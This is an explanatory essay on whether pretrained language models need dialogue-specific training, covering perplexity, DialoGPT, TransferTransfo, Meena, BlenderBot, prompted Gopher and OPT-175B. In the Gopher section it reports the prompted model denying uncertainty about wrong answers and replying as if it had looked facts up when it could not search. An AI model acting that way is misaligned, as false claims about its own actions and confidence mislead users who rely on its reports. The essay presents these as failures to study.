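# Do Pretrained Language Models Need Dialogue-Specific Training?

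## What the question asks and how a language model handles a conversation

A language model is a computer system that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Large language models learn to do this from enormous collections of writing, which include a good deal of conversation, such as dialogue in novels, printed interviews, and threads on internet forums. A dialogue system is a program that converses with people, such as a customer-service agent or a general assistant like ChatGPT, and most new ones are built around a language model. The question is whether general training already enables a model to converse competently, or whether developers have to train it further on dialogue, and if so, on what kind.

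People who disagree about whether pretrained language models need dialogue-specific training are often talking about different things. "Dialogue training" can refer to at least four procedures, and "it can hold a conversation" can describe what a model does under ideal conditions or what it does when someone just types a message to it.

### How a conversation becomes text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes how the model takes in all the tokens so far and gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For example, after "so long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one.

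Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to give higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

Nothing in that procedure refers to speakers, so whoever gives a language model a conversation has to write it as one string and decide how to mark who is talking. Conventions differ. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), which tests how models continue recorded interviews, presents five turns, one per line, each after an anonymised speaker label. The prompt also names the next speaker and summarises what the next turn should convey, leaving only the wording to the model.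 *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026), a study of a small Turkish model that predicts changes of speaker, ends each turn with a special token and supplies the speaker's identity alongside the text. Chat assistants use a template that marks each message with its role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook on post-training, shows how such a template turns a conversation of any length into a single token sequence that ends with the start of an assistant message, with no content yet.

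The model's reply is whatever it predicts from there. Write h for the history (everything said so far, labels included) and r₁ … rₙ for the tokens of the reply. Then

P(r₁ … rₙ | h) = P(r₁ | h) × P(r₂ | h, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | h, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

and every factor on the right is an ordinary next-token prediction. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, used this formula to train a model on Reddit threads. They pointed out that it extends to a whole conversation: the probability of everything after the opening turn is the product of the probabilities of each turn given the turns before it. One pass over a ten-turn thread therefore trains the model on nine replies.

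The same formula applies to the next paragraph of a novel or the next step of a recipe. It means a language model can assign a probability to any reply, but it takes testing to find out whether the model gives higher probabilities to replies a person might sensibly make at that point.

Treating talk as a string has two practical consequences. First, a base model writes both sides of the conversation. At the end of one speaker's turn, the most likely continuation is often the other speaker's label, so the model writes that speaker's turn as well, and then the next. Using it as a chatbot requires cutting it off, usually with a chosen string that halts generation as soon as the model produces it, as Barolo (2026) describes in *From Tokens to Agents*. Second, a string has a single order, while people sometimes talk at the same time. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers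 in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025) puts both speakers' tokens in one sequence, with the listener's small noises inserted among the main speaker's words. The string shows that the listener made a noise and roughly where, but not how long a pause lasted or whether the two voices overlapped, unless the transcriber adds a notation for it.

### Surprisal and perplexity

Much of the evidence on this question comes from measuring how well a model predicts real human conversation. The basic quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisal of a whole turn is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

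That sum grows with length, which makes it a poor way to compare a long turn with a short one. Perplexity corrects for this. For a text of n tokens it is the inverse of the probability of the whole text, with the nth root taken:

perplexity = P(x₁ … xₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose someone asks "Should I book the room?" and the reply is "Maybe ask Tom first", which we can treat as four tokens. A model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. We can also calculate it from the tokens' surprisals, which are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. They average 2 bits per token, and 2² = 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

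Lower perplexity is better, and a model can reduce its perplexity without any change in the number of options. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. On the text "red red red red blue", a model that gives each word equal probability has a perplexity of 3, while a model that has learned to give red a probability of 80 percent and the other two words 10 percent each has a perplexity of 1.89.

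The textbook's chapter on *Large Language Models* warns that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, because n changes. Speaker labels can also lower perplexity without the model predicting the words any better. In a two-person chat with strict alternation, the next label is nearly certain. Adding one such token, with probability 1, to the reply about Tom lowers its perplexity from 4 to about 3.03. A lower perplexity need not mean better replies, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people said, which is related to how well it would talk in their place but not the same. Zhang and colleagues stress that conversation allows many good answers to the same remark, more than translation or summarising does. An excellent reply can therefore be improbable.

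### Four kinds of dialogue training

Continued pretraining on conversations uses the same procedure as the original pretraining, but on a large body of dialogue. The model learns to predict every token, whichever speaker it comes from. DialoGPT, for example, builds on the base model GPT-2 and was trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit.

Fine-tuning on a dialogue dataset usually works the same way as continued pretraining, but on a much smaller, chosen set of conversations, often ones that people produced for the purpose. For example, TransferTransfo, a system from 2019, was fine-tuned on chats between people playing assigned characters. The two methods differ in scale and intent, and *Large Language Models* calls both "finetuning".

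Instruction tuning is less like conversation than its usual chat format suggests. The training examples pair a request with a good answer, and many of the requests are tasks such as translating a sentence or labelling a review as positive or negative. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but the training software masks the request so that the loss is computed only on the answer. For examples with several turns, The RLHF Book describes two common methods, which compute the loss on either all the assistant's turns or only the last one. Both leave out the user's turns, so the model practises only the assistant's side of a conversation. The datasets can be small. Barolo puts the number of human-written demonstrations used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, at roughly 13,000, though developers now often use millions.

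Preference training starts from comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training then makes replies like the chosen one more probable and replies like the rejected one less probable. Jurafsky and Martin note that this teaches the model what to avoid saying, which instruction tuning does not. In one of their examples, a user who is going to the cinema asks the model to pretend to be her and chat with her daughter, who is home alone. The preferred reply declines and suggests a babysitter, while the rejected reply cheerfully agrees and asks for the daughter's name. The rejected reply is good conversation, since it is fluent, fits the request and moves the exchange along, but the conduct is wrong. The preferred reply does not have to be correct either. In another example, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the chosen answer is false but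 better than the alternative.

Today's assistant models typically go through instruction tuning and preference training. They also typically get reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has little to do with dialogue. But a model may need one kind of training and not another, depending on its task. A program that predicts when a caller is about to stop speaking needs transcripts of people talking, but not ranked answers. A homework helper has to answer questions and sometimes refuse, but may never need to produce an "mhm". A result showing that one of the four procedures helps, or fails to help, is therefore weak evidence about the other three.

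### What a model can do and what it does by default

A base model given only the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two such failures from OpenAI's early work. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote an English sentence about a small dog crossing the road. They conclude that pretraining is very powerful but not sufficient.

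However, the same chapter also gives an example of a prompt that leads to an answer. Given "Q: Who wrote The Origin of Species? A:", a good language model predicts "Charles" and then "Darwin" as the likely next words, because its training text contains many question-and-answer lists in that format. The failures therefore show that a base model given a bare request will, by default, continue the kind of document in which that request might appear. They are weak evidence about what the model can do with a suitable prompt.

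Much of the dispute comes from confusing what a model can do with what it does by default. The RLHF Book suggests an exercise with a small open model, the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Before instruction tuning, it rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops where it should. But the exercise puts the base model at a disadvantage because it uses a chat template, a format that was probably rare in the model's training data. A fair test of ability would use the kind of transcript that was common in that data. Barolo also compares defaults, giving the same instruction to the base and instruction-tuned versions of one three-billion-parameter model.

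The opposite mistake is to credit pretraining with a skill that the prompt may have taught. Models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, so success with a long prompt of worked examples does not prove that pretraining had already supplied the skill. It is hard to say how much this matters. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance, which suggests that examples mainly show the model what the task is and what the output should look like. If so, the model largely had the ability before it saw the prompt.

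A model's default behavior still matters, because ordinary users type bare requests and will not write a transcript to get an answer from a base model. A developer can do this for them by placing a fixed prompt before whatever the user types, so the practical question is how well a base model can handle conversation with a fixed prompt.

The distinction between default behavior and ability also applies to fully trained models. According to Jurafsky and Martin, current language models tend to avoid clarification questions and so act on wrong guesses about what the user wants. This finding describes their default behavior, and determining whether they also lack the ability requires a separate test.

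### The parts of a conversation

An invented phone call can introduce most of the vocabulary of conversation research. Mara phones her flatmate Joel about the spare key. She says, "I left it with the neighbour, the one on the second floor, so just ring her bell." Joel says "mhm" just after the word "neighbour", while Mara is still talking. When she has finished, he asks, "The one with the dog?", and Mara answers, "No, the flat opposite."

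A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk before another speaker takes over. There are three here: Mara's message, Joel's question and Mara's answer. Kendrick and Holler (2024), in *Conversation*, explain that speakers build turns out of units with recognisable endings, and that another speaker may take over at each ending, which is usually called a transition relevance place. Mara's first turn has one after "neighbour", because "I left it with the neighbour" could have been the whole message, and others after "floor" and "bell", but none after "with the". Joel could have started at the first of these places but didn't. Jurafsky and Martin observe that the next speaker mostly begins with hardly any pause because people can usually tell when an ending is coming.

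*TurnGPT* scores every word by the probability that the next token marks a change of speaker. If a model has learned the pattern, that probability should be appreciable after "neighbour" and close to zero after "the". Next-token prediction could therefore capture transition relevance places, at least in part, from text alone.

Joel's "mhm" is a backchannel, a short signal from the listener that does not take the turn. It is optional, and Mara need not respond to it. His question about the dog is a grounding act, an utterance that builds or checks shared understanding. Without it, he might have rung the wrong bell. The two categories overlap. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scale, developed by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer, of ways a listener can show understanding. It runs from continuing to pay attention, through saying "uh-huh", to paraphrasing the speaker or repeating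 their words exactly, so a backchannel is a weak form of grounding. A dialogue system could handle some of these acts well and others badly. For example, it might give Joel correct directions to the second floor without finding out that he had the wrong neighbour in mind.

There are three competing views on how much of this a base model can already do. The first is that conversation differs enough from other writing that a model needs training on dialogue itself. Microsoft's researchers built DialoGPT on this premise. The second is that a large base model has already learned to converse and needs only a well-made prompt. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, became a leading example of this view. The third is that pretraining teaches a model to converse, but an assistant's conduct, especially its safety and truthfulness, requires further training of the kind Google gave LaMDA in 2022.

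## The case for training on dialogue

Around 2019, people building chatbots from base models had a clear reason to train them further: the untuned models did not take turns. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Knowledgeable to Ground Open Domain Dialogues?*, Zhao, Wu and Xu (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the beginnings of chats from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one person tells another about a topic. GPT-2's replies averaged 402 tokens, while the people in those chats wrote about 16 words at a time. Capping the length mostly made the replies ungrammatical, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 was unsuitable for dialogue without further training.

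The 402 tokens describe GPT-2's default behaviour, and stopping generation at the next speaker's label could have changed that. The only remedy Zhao and colleagues name is the length cap, which can cut a reply off mid-sentence. To make a serious case for dialogue training, researchers have to show that it improves more than the length of the replies.

Researchers had reason to expect dialogue-specific training to help. Earlier neural chatbots contradicted themselves and often answered "I don't know". Conversation also has two participants, whose goals may compete, and online chat is full of abbreviations and mistakes that edited prose lacks. If most of a model's training text isn't conversation, training it on conversation should make it better at predicting what people say to each other.

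### From books to small talk

The first influential attempt was *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019), which fine-tuned OpenAI's original GPT on a set of chats called PersonaChat. GPT was a 12-layer model pretrained only on books, more than 7,000 unpublished works that included many romance, fantasy and adventure novels. In PersonaChat, pairs of paid workers got to know each other in character. Each worker received a persona of a few sentences, such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children".

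A novel is one unlabelled stream of text, whereas PersonaChat has two speakers and a persona, so Wolf and colleagues changed the model's input. For each reply, the model received the speaker's persona, followed by the last three to five turns. A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the sum of one embedding for the word and one for its position. Wolf and colleagues added a third, which marks the token as part of the persona, the first speaker's words or the second speaker's words. The model had to learn these new embeddings from PersonaChat alone. Wolf and colleagues also reused the same positions for every persona sentence so that their order would not matter.

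Fine-tuning then minimised two losses at once. One was the usual next-token loss. For the other, the software attached several candidate replies to the same conversation: the real one and between two and six that it had drawn at random from elsewhere. A small classifier scored each candidate from the model's internal state at the last token, and the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real reply. The total was

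L = 2 × L(next token) + L(next utterance)

The second term penalises the model for failing to distinguish a fitting reply from a fluent but irrelevant one. The procedure took about ten hours on four graphics processors. To produce a reply, the system generated several candidates and ranked them by combining their probability with the classifier's score. Giving the classifier more weight kept replies closer to the persona but made them less varied.

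On a hidden test set, TransferTransfo reached a perplexity of 16.28, against 29.8 for a sequence-to-sequence baseline, an older design in which one network encodes the conversation and another generates the reply. It also picked the real next utterance out of 20 candidates 80.7 percent of the time (Hits@1), compared with 55.2 percent for the best baseline. Wolf and colleagues call these "absolute" improvements of 45 and 46 percent, but the percentages are relative, and Hits@1 rose by 25.5 points. They caution that the perplexity may be low partly because many chats open with the same greetings and because speakers copy from their personas.

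These results are weaker evidence for dialogue training than they look. Wolf and colleagues report no run that omits either pretraining or fine-tuning, so we can't separate the effect of the books from that of the dialogue. The baselines also trained on PersonaChat, so access to those conversations doesn't explain why TransferTransfo outperformed them. Pretraining on books is an obvious candidate, along with the larger network and the second loss.

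The scores came from a competition, and the ranking changed when people judged the systems. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) report in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that the entry from Wolf's company, Hugging Face, beat all 22 other teams on every automatic measure. Paid workers then chatted briefly with six of the systems and rated how much they enjoyed each chat on a scale from 1 to 4. Hugging Face scored 2.68, second to the team Lost in Conversation at 3.11, while human partners scored 3.48.

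The winner also built on GPT but trained on more conversation, adding Reddit comments and the DailyDialog dataset to PersonaChat. That fits the case for dialogue training, though the two systems differed in other ways too. The organisers tentatively suggest that the Hugging Face system lost because it asked too many questions. Over 100 conversations, it began 107 replies with a question word, while people did so 12 times. The automatic measures could not detect this because they scored one reply at a time. One of them, which counted words shared with the real reply, was so weak that always answering "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entrant on that measure.

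Dinan and colleagues concluded that large transformers needed more text than PersonaChat supplied, but that the extra text did not have to be dialogue. They list a different pretraining corpus for the Hugging Face entry than Wolf and colleagues do, but both corpora consist largely of text that is not explicitly conversational.

### What 147 million Reddit exchanges added

DialoGPT tested the idea with far more conversation. Zhang and colleagues turned each path through a Reddit discussion, from the opening post to a final reply, into a separate training conversation. They removed exchanges that contained web links, offensive phrases or more than 200 words, along with replies that had none of the 50 most common English words and so were probably in another language. They also removed the blandest replies, which consisted almost entirely of three-word sequences that occurred more than a thousand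 times in the data. About 1.8 billion words remained after filtering.

Even after this filtering, a model that picks probable replies will tend to pick dull ones. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by training a second model to predict the earlier turn from the reply. Suppose someone writes, "My bike was stolen outside the library." The reply "That's awful" could follow almost any bad news, so this backward model would give the original message a low probability. It would give the message a much higher probability if the reply were "Does the library have cameras?" DialoGPT generated 16 candidate replies, and the software kept the one from which the backward model could best predict the user's message. Training DialoGPT directly to maximize this probability failed because the model learned to repeat the user's message word for word.

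With this reranking, judges preferred DialoGPT's single replies to real Reddit replies for relevance by 48 percent to 43, with the rest undecided. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because many of the human replies were erratic or relied on memes that the judges did not know.

The closest comparison for judging how much of this came from training on dialogue is in DialoGPT's results on DSTC-7, a public challenge that also used Reddit conversations. A model labelled "GPT(345M)" scored 1.06 percent on BLEU-4, which measures how many four-word sequences a reply shares with human replies, and the DialoGPT model of the same size scored 2.31 percent. If "GPT(345M)" were plain GPT-2, this would be direct evidence that dialogue training helps.

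But Zhang and colleagues never explain how they produced the GPT-2 baseline. Its replies had an average length of 14.7, close to DialoGPT's 16.9, so GPT-2 was almost certainly not left to generate text freely, as it was for Zhao and colleagues. Either someone cut the output short or the model had already had some training on short replies. Microsoft's code page for DialoGPT omits the baseline's results. It does give a command for fine-tuning DialoGPT on the challenge's own conversations, so DialoGPT may have had an extra stage of training that the baseline lacked. Given these uncertainties, the gap in BLEU-4 is weak evidence for training on dialogue.

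Zhang and colleagues describe another comparison much more clearly. They trained DialoGPT at three sizes, starting from either GPT-2 or random weights, and tested the models on 6,000 Reddit conversations. NIST and METEOR, like BLEU, measure overlap with human replies, and NIST gives more credit for informative words. The last column measures variety as the share of two-word sequences that were distinct.

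| Parameters | Starting point | NIST-4 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | Random weights | 1.37 | 1.77% | 6.17% | 15.9% |
| 117 million | GPT-2 | 2.41 | 1.55% | 7.53% | 39.9% |
| 345 million | Random weights | 3.08 | 4.59% | 9.34% | 25.6% |
| 345 million | GPT-2 | 3.06 | 4.56% | 9.81% | 26.3% |
| 762 million | Random weights | 3.10 | 5.19% | 9.53% | 29.3% |
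| 762 million | GPT-2 | 2.90 | 5.25% | 9.66% | 29.9% |

Starting with GPT-2 greatly improved the smallest model's scores on every measure except BLEU-4, which fell slightly. At 345 million parameters, the versions with and without GPT-2 initialization scored nearly the same.

Both sides can use this table. Supporters of dialogue training can argue that models learn conversation from dialogue and don't need general text, since the larger models did almost as well when trained on Reddit alone as on Reddit plus all the web text used to train GPT-2. Their opponents can reply that general text must teach something useful for conversation, because web pages that nobody had selected for their dialogue made the smallest model's replies more varied and closer to what people wrote.

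Neither reading establishes whether dialogue training is necessary, because all six models were trained on Reddit. Testing that would have required varying the dialogue and holding the general text constant, but the experiment did the reverse. The test conversations also came from Reddit, which favours any model that has learned how Reddit users write.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to the reverse experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and DialoGPT, both with 345 million parameters, on the roughly 18,000 training conversations in Wizard of Wikipedia, and asked four annotators to judge replies to 500 conversations on familiar topics. The annotators found 80.4 percent of GPT-2's replies coherent, compared with 77.8 percent of DialoGPT's. GPT-2 also gave correct information slightly more often. DialoGPT without this fine-tuning managed only 62 percent for coherence, and its replies were often generic.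 (Word-overlap scores favoured the fine-tuned DialoGPT over the fine-tuned GPT-2, but those scores had already proved unreliable at ConvAI2.)

Training on 147 million Reddit exchanges left a model poorly prepared for a different kind of conversation. Once that model and one without the Reddit training were both fine-tuned on a small set of the right kind, annotators saw no advantage from the Reddit training. This is good evidence for fine-tuning a model of that size on conversations like the ones it will have. It is also evidence that the model doesn't need enormous quantities of dialogue.

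### Models pretrained on dialogue alone

In 2020, two companies went further and left out the general text. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained only on 40 billion words of social media conversations. Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and then whether it was specific to the conversation. The second rating was necessary because a program that always answered "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70 percent of the time, more often than DialoGPT. In free-ranging chats, the average of the two scores was 72 percent for Meena, 48 percent for DialoGPT and 86 percent for people.

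The best theoretical argument for this approach also comes from Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of the model and found that those with lower perplexity on held-out conversations, meaning they better predicted what people would say next, got better results in the human scores. Perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in those scores. If that holds generally, developers should train on conversation, because that is the text their models need to predict well.

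The comparison with DialoGPT is weaker evidence about the value of dialogue data, since both models were trained on it. Meena was also more than three times as large and was trained on over 20 times as many words, and DialoGPT was tested without its reranker, which Microsoft had not released. No general model of Meena's size was tested.

Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained Facebook's BlenderBot 1 on dialogue in two stages, which they describe in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. They first pretrained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, which they considered useful but noisy, and closer to group discussion than to two people talking. They then fine-tuned it on about 460,000 utterances from four smaller datasets, including PersonaChat for personality and Wizard of Wikipedia for knowledge. The third dataset contained conversations in which one person listens sympathetically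 to another's troubles, and the fourth combined all these skills.

This small addition made judges prefer BlenderBot much more often. Roller and colleagues showed them pairs of conversations, one with BlenderBot and one with Meena, and asked which speaker they would rather talk to at length. The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot won 53 percent of the time after Reddit training alone and 75 percent after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made a 90-million-parameter version safer, reducing the share of its replies to Reddit threads flagged by a safety classifier from 17.8 percent to 9.5 percent. The classifier flagged 18.5 percent of the human replies on Reddit, so the model had learned to write unsafe replies from its Reddit training.

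However, the 75 percent also depended on a 20-token minimum reply length, which Roller and colleagues imposed on BlenderBot without any training. Without that minimum, the same fine-tuned model averaged 9.5 tokens per reply, about half the length of people's replies to each other, and won only 50 percent of its comparisons with Meena. GPT-2's replies were too long rather than too short, but for both models, reply length was a poor guide to what the model could do.

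### What a chatbot loses without general text

*EVA2.0* (Gu, Wen and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a Chinese chatbot loses when it is trained without general text. It compared two versions of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. One learned only from dialogue, mostly from social media. The other started from CPM, a general Chinese language model, and then trained on the same dialogue.

Starting from a generally pretrained model raised the score on factual questions from 0.16 to 0.50, but lowered specificity from 0.70 to 0.62 and sensibleness from 0.76 to 0.74. Gu and colleagues wanted a bot for casual chat, so they chose the version without general pretraining. They acknowledge that it makes factual errors, including one about the world's highest mountain.

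The human tests were small. With 50 factual questions, the improvement amounts to about 17 more correct answers, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the loss in specificity comes from a handful of replies. Automatic scores on 10,000 multi-turn conversations are some evidence that the loss is real, since BLEU-4 fell from 2.89 to 1.84 when training started from a general model. But these scores measure resemblance to social media replies, so a model also trained on long documents may score lower just because it writes differently.

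This is the most favourable result for dialogue-only training, because it suggests that general text can harm conversational ability, not just fail to improve it. But a chatbot that answers only one factual question in six correctly has limited uses. The result supports controlling the mixture of training text rather than removing general text from it.

EVA2.0 also exposed a weakness in the data that all these projects relied on. When Gu and colleagues added markers for two alternating speakers to a smaller version of the model, much as Wolf and colleagues had done, its scores fell. Their social media data did not record who wrote each message, so they had to treat every thread as a conversation between two people. A large "dialogue" corpus may contain little of the two-person conversation a chatbot needs to produce.

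### Do the results carry over to larger models?

Nearly all the direct comparisons between general and dialogue training used models with fewer than three billion parameters, and many used models with a few hundred million. Only some of the findings seem likely to hold for larger models.

Fine-tuning on a small, well-chosen dialogue dataset helped at every model size that Roller and colleagues tried. It cut BlenderBot's average perplexity on the four datasets by about a third each time, from 20.51 to 13.76 at 90 million parameters, from 13.71 to 8.98 at 2.7 billion, and from 12.95 to 8.59 at 9.4 billion. The smallest model splits text into tokens differently, so its figures are only roughly comparable with the others. Increasing the model's size from 2.7 billion to 9.4 billion parameters lowered perplexity much less than fine-tuning did.

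But perplexity on those datasets mostly shows how well a model has adapted to their writing style, and it did not always match what people liked. In a direct comparison, judges found the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot more engaging than the 9.4-billion-parameter version 56 percent of the time, even though the larger model had lower perplexity. The close relationship Adiwardana and colleagues found was among versions of Meena trained on the same data, and it may not hold between models that differ more.

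The effect of general pretraining is harder to extrapolate to larger models. In DialoGPT it had almost vanished by 345 million parameters, but in EVA2.0, at eight times that size, it tripled the score on factual questions. The most likely explanation is that the two projects measured different things. DialoGPT was scored on how closely its replies resembled Reddit's, and a model could learn to write such replies from a large amount of Reddit data with little help from general pretraining.

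GPT-2's failure is the finding least applicable to larger models. A larger base model will still run past the end of its turn if nothing stops it, but it may be much better at using a prompt that sets out a conversation and shows what a good reply looks like. None of these studies tested this possibility. BlenderBot's comparison started from a model already trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, so even the 9.4-billion-parameter results cannot show how a general model of that size would have performed without dialogue training. The studies also covered only open-ended chat, and a system that books flights has different needs. Meta ran a direct test at a much larger scale in 2022, comparing BlenderBot 1 with OPT-175B, a general model about 500 times the size of the GPT-2 that Zhao and colleagues had rejected.

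## The case that a prompt is enough

OPT-175B had no fine-tuning on dialogue before that comparison. DeepMind had tried the same approach a year earlier with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model described in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021). In both cases, only the prompt indicated that the text was a conversation.

Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Bot*, had already argued that a few example conversations in a prompt could replace dialogue training. They tested models of up to six billion parameters on 11 dialogue datasets and said the largest performed comparably to fully trained dialogue models. But they relied on automatic measures such as word overlap and perplexity, which they acknowledged were not ideal for casual chat. The Gopher study instead asked people which replies they preferred.

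### From a bare question to a conversation

Rae and colleagues first gave Gopher only the question "What am I thinking?" and sampled three continuations. One was a first-person story about someone awake in bed at 12:37 on a Friday night. Another read like a blog post by someone who needed to list films to see now that the Golden Globes were over. The third was more questions, beginning with "Where am I headed?" Gopher had continued a document instead of answering, as base models do by default.

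To make a chatbot, Rae and colleagues put about 800 tokens of text before the user's first message. The text introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable, polite AI assistant called Gopher, then gives thirteen invented exchanges. In one, the user types gibberish and the assistant asks them to rephrase. In another, the user mentions a tingling leg and the assistant recommends a doctor. When the user asks whether Joe Biden is a better president than his predecessor, the assistant replies that it was trained not to have political opinions. Gopher had no such training, so the reply describes a fictional character that the model is meant to keep playing.

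The software adds each new message after the label "User:", writes the label "Gopher:", and lets the model continue until it starts to write the user's next turn.

With this prompt, Gopher took turns, gave replies of a sensible length and stayed on topic. In a conversation about cell biology, it answered follow-up questions and supplied a correct Wikipedia link, though it wrongly called all single-celled organisms prokaryotes. In another conversation, it named the wrong winner of a tennis tournament, got a simple equation wrong and then denied being uncertain about its answers. It also offered to look facts up and, when the user agreed, replied as if it had, although it could not search for anything.

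Most of these failures concern truth, but some concern conversation. For example, Gopher said that a Tyrannosaurus weighed up to 10 tons, then said in its next reply that the dinosaur was about three times as heavy as a poodle. Rae and colleagues report that successes and failures were both common, but this was their impression from their own chats, not a measurement.

### Why a prompt changes the output

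The prompt leaves the model's weights alone. It becomes part of the history h in the formula for the probability of a reply, and every later token depends on it. We can picture the effect by supposing that the model weighs up what kind of document it is continuing. If d stands for a kind of document, such as a diary or an interview, then

P(reply | text) = Σ P(d | text) × P(reply | d, text)

where the sum runs over all kinds of document. A bare question fits many of them, so the continuation could be a diary entry or a list. A long stretch of labelled turns fits hardly anything except a transcript.

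Some invented numbers show how fast this can happen. Suppose a bare question has a 5 percent chance of coming from a transcript, or odds of 1 to 19, and each labelled turn is 20 times as likely in a transcript as in other text. One turn raises the odds to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51 percent. A second raises them to 400 to 19, or about 95 percent, and a third brings the probability to 99.8 percent. The rest of the prompt can then indicate what sort of transcript it is and whether the second speaker is rude or helpful.

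This is a simplification, because a language model has no explicit list of document types. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula in which the unknown is the speaker's state of mind instead of the type of document. Madotto and colleagues apply the same logic in a chatbot that has one example prompt for each skill, such as discussing an encyclopedia article or responding to someone's troubles. The software picks the prompt that makes the user's conversation so far most probable, which also requires no training.

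On this account, a prompt selects from patterns the model has already learned, which is the main reason to think base models already know how to converse. But Gopher's prompt contains 13 demonstrations of good replies, and the prompt's success doesn't show how much the model learned from them.

### Prompted Gopher against tuned Gopher

Rae and colleagues then tested whether dialogue training improved on the prompt. They searched the web portion of Gopher's pretraining data for text laid out like an interview, with at least six consecutive paragraphs that each started with a speaker's label and two labels that strictly alternated. They fine-tuned Gopher on this material for about 5 billion tokens, more text than DialoGPT's whole training set contained.

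Participants then held conversations in which, at each turn, they picked the reply they preferred from two options, one from the prompted model and one from the tuned model. Over 1,400 ratings, they chose the tuned model's reply half the time (0.50 ± 0.04). This surprised Rae and colleagues, who had expected the tuning to help.

Only one of the two replies could become part of the conversation, and the experimenters decided in advance which model would supply it, whatever the participant chose. If the prompted model always supplied it, that model would be replying to a history written partly in its own style, which might give it an advantage. Rae and colleagues therefore also ran the test with the tuned model continuing the dialogue. Preference for the tuned model was then 0.49 ± 0.04, so which model continued the dialogue made no detectable difference.

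If the ratings were split evenly between the two versions of the test, ±0.04 is about the expected margin of error at 95 percent confidence. The tuned model could have been slightly better or worse, but a large improvement would have shown up.

However, both models received the same 800-token prompt, so the study measured only what tuning adds to a prompt. It does not show how the tuned model would have handled a message without the prompt, where tuning had the most to contribute.

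The tuning data also came from a web collection that Gopher had already been trained on. Pretraining took 48 percent of its 300 billion tokens from that collection, enough to cover a little over a quarter of it, so many of the individual interviews may have been new to the model. But tuning only gave the model more training on the same kind of text, without adding examples that people had written or chosen to show how a good chatbot replies. The study is good evidence that extra training on ordinary web dialogue adds little to a well-prompted model of this size, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of new or better dialogue data.

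### OPT-175B with two speaker labels

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, gave their model much less help. They marked alternate turns "Person 1:" and "Person 2:" but used no other prompting, such as a description of an assistant or example answers.

They compared OPT-175B with BlenderBot 1 and with the Reddit model that Meta fine-tuned to make BlenderBot 1. The first four test sets below match BlenderBot's fine-tuning data (ConvAI2 is the competition version of PersonaChat). None of the three models had trained on the fifth, Wizard of Internet, in which one person looks things up online for the other. Word overlap runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

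| Test set | Perplexity: Reddit model | Perplexity: BlenderBot 1 | Perplexity: OPT-175B | Word overlap: BlenderBot 1 | Word overlap: OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 21.0 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 0.189 | 0.152 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 11.6 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 0.192 | 0.149 |
| Blended Skill Talk | 17.4 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 0.178 | 0.162 |
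| Wizard of Internet | 18.0 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 0.154 | 0.147 |

OPT-175B almost matched BlenderBot on ConvAI2, even though BlenderBot had trained on conversations from that dataset. OPT was further behind on Empathetic Dialogues, but its perplexity was clearly lower on Wizard of Internet, which BlenderBot had not trained on. This suggests that much of BlenderBot's lead on other datasets came from learning their style.

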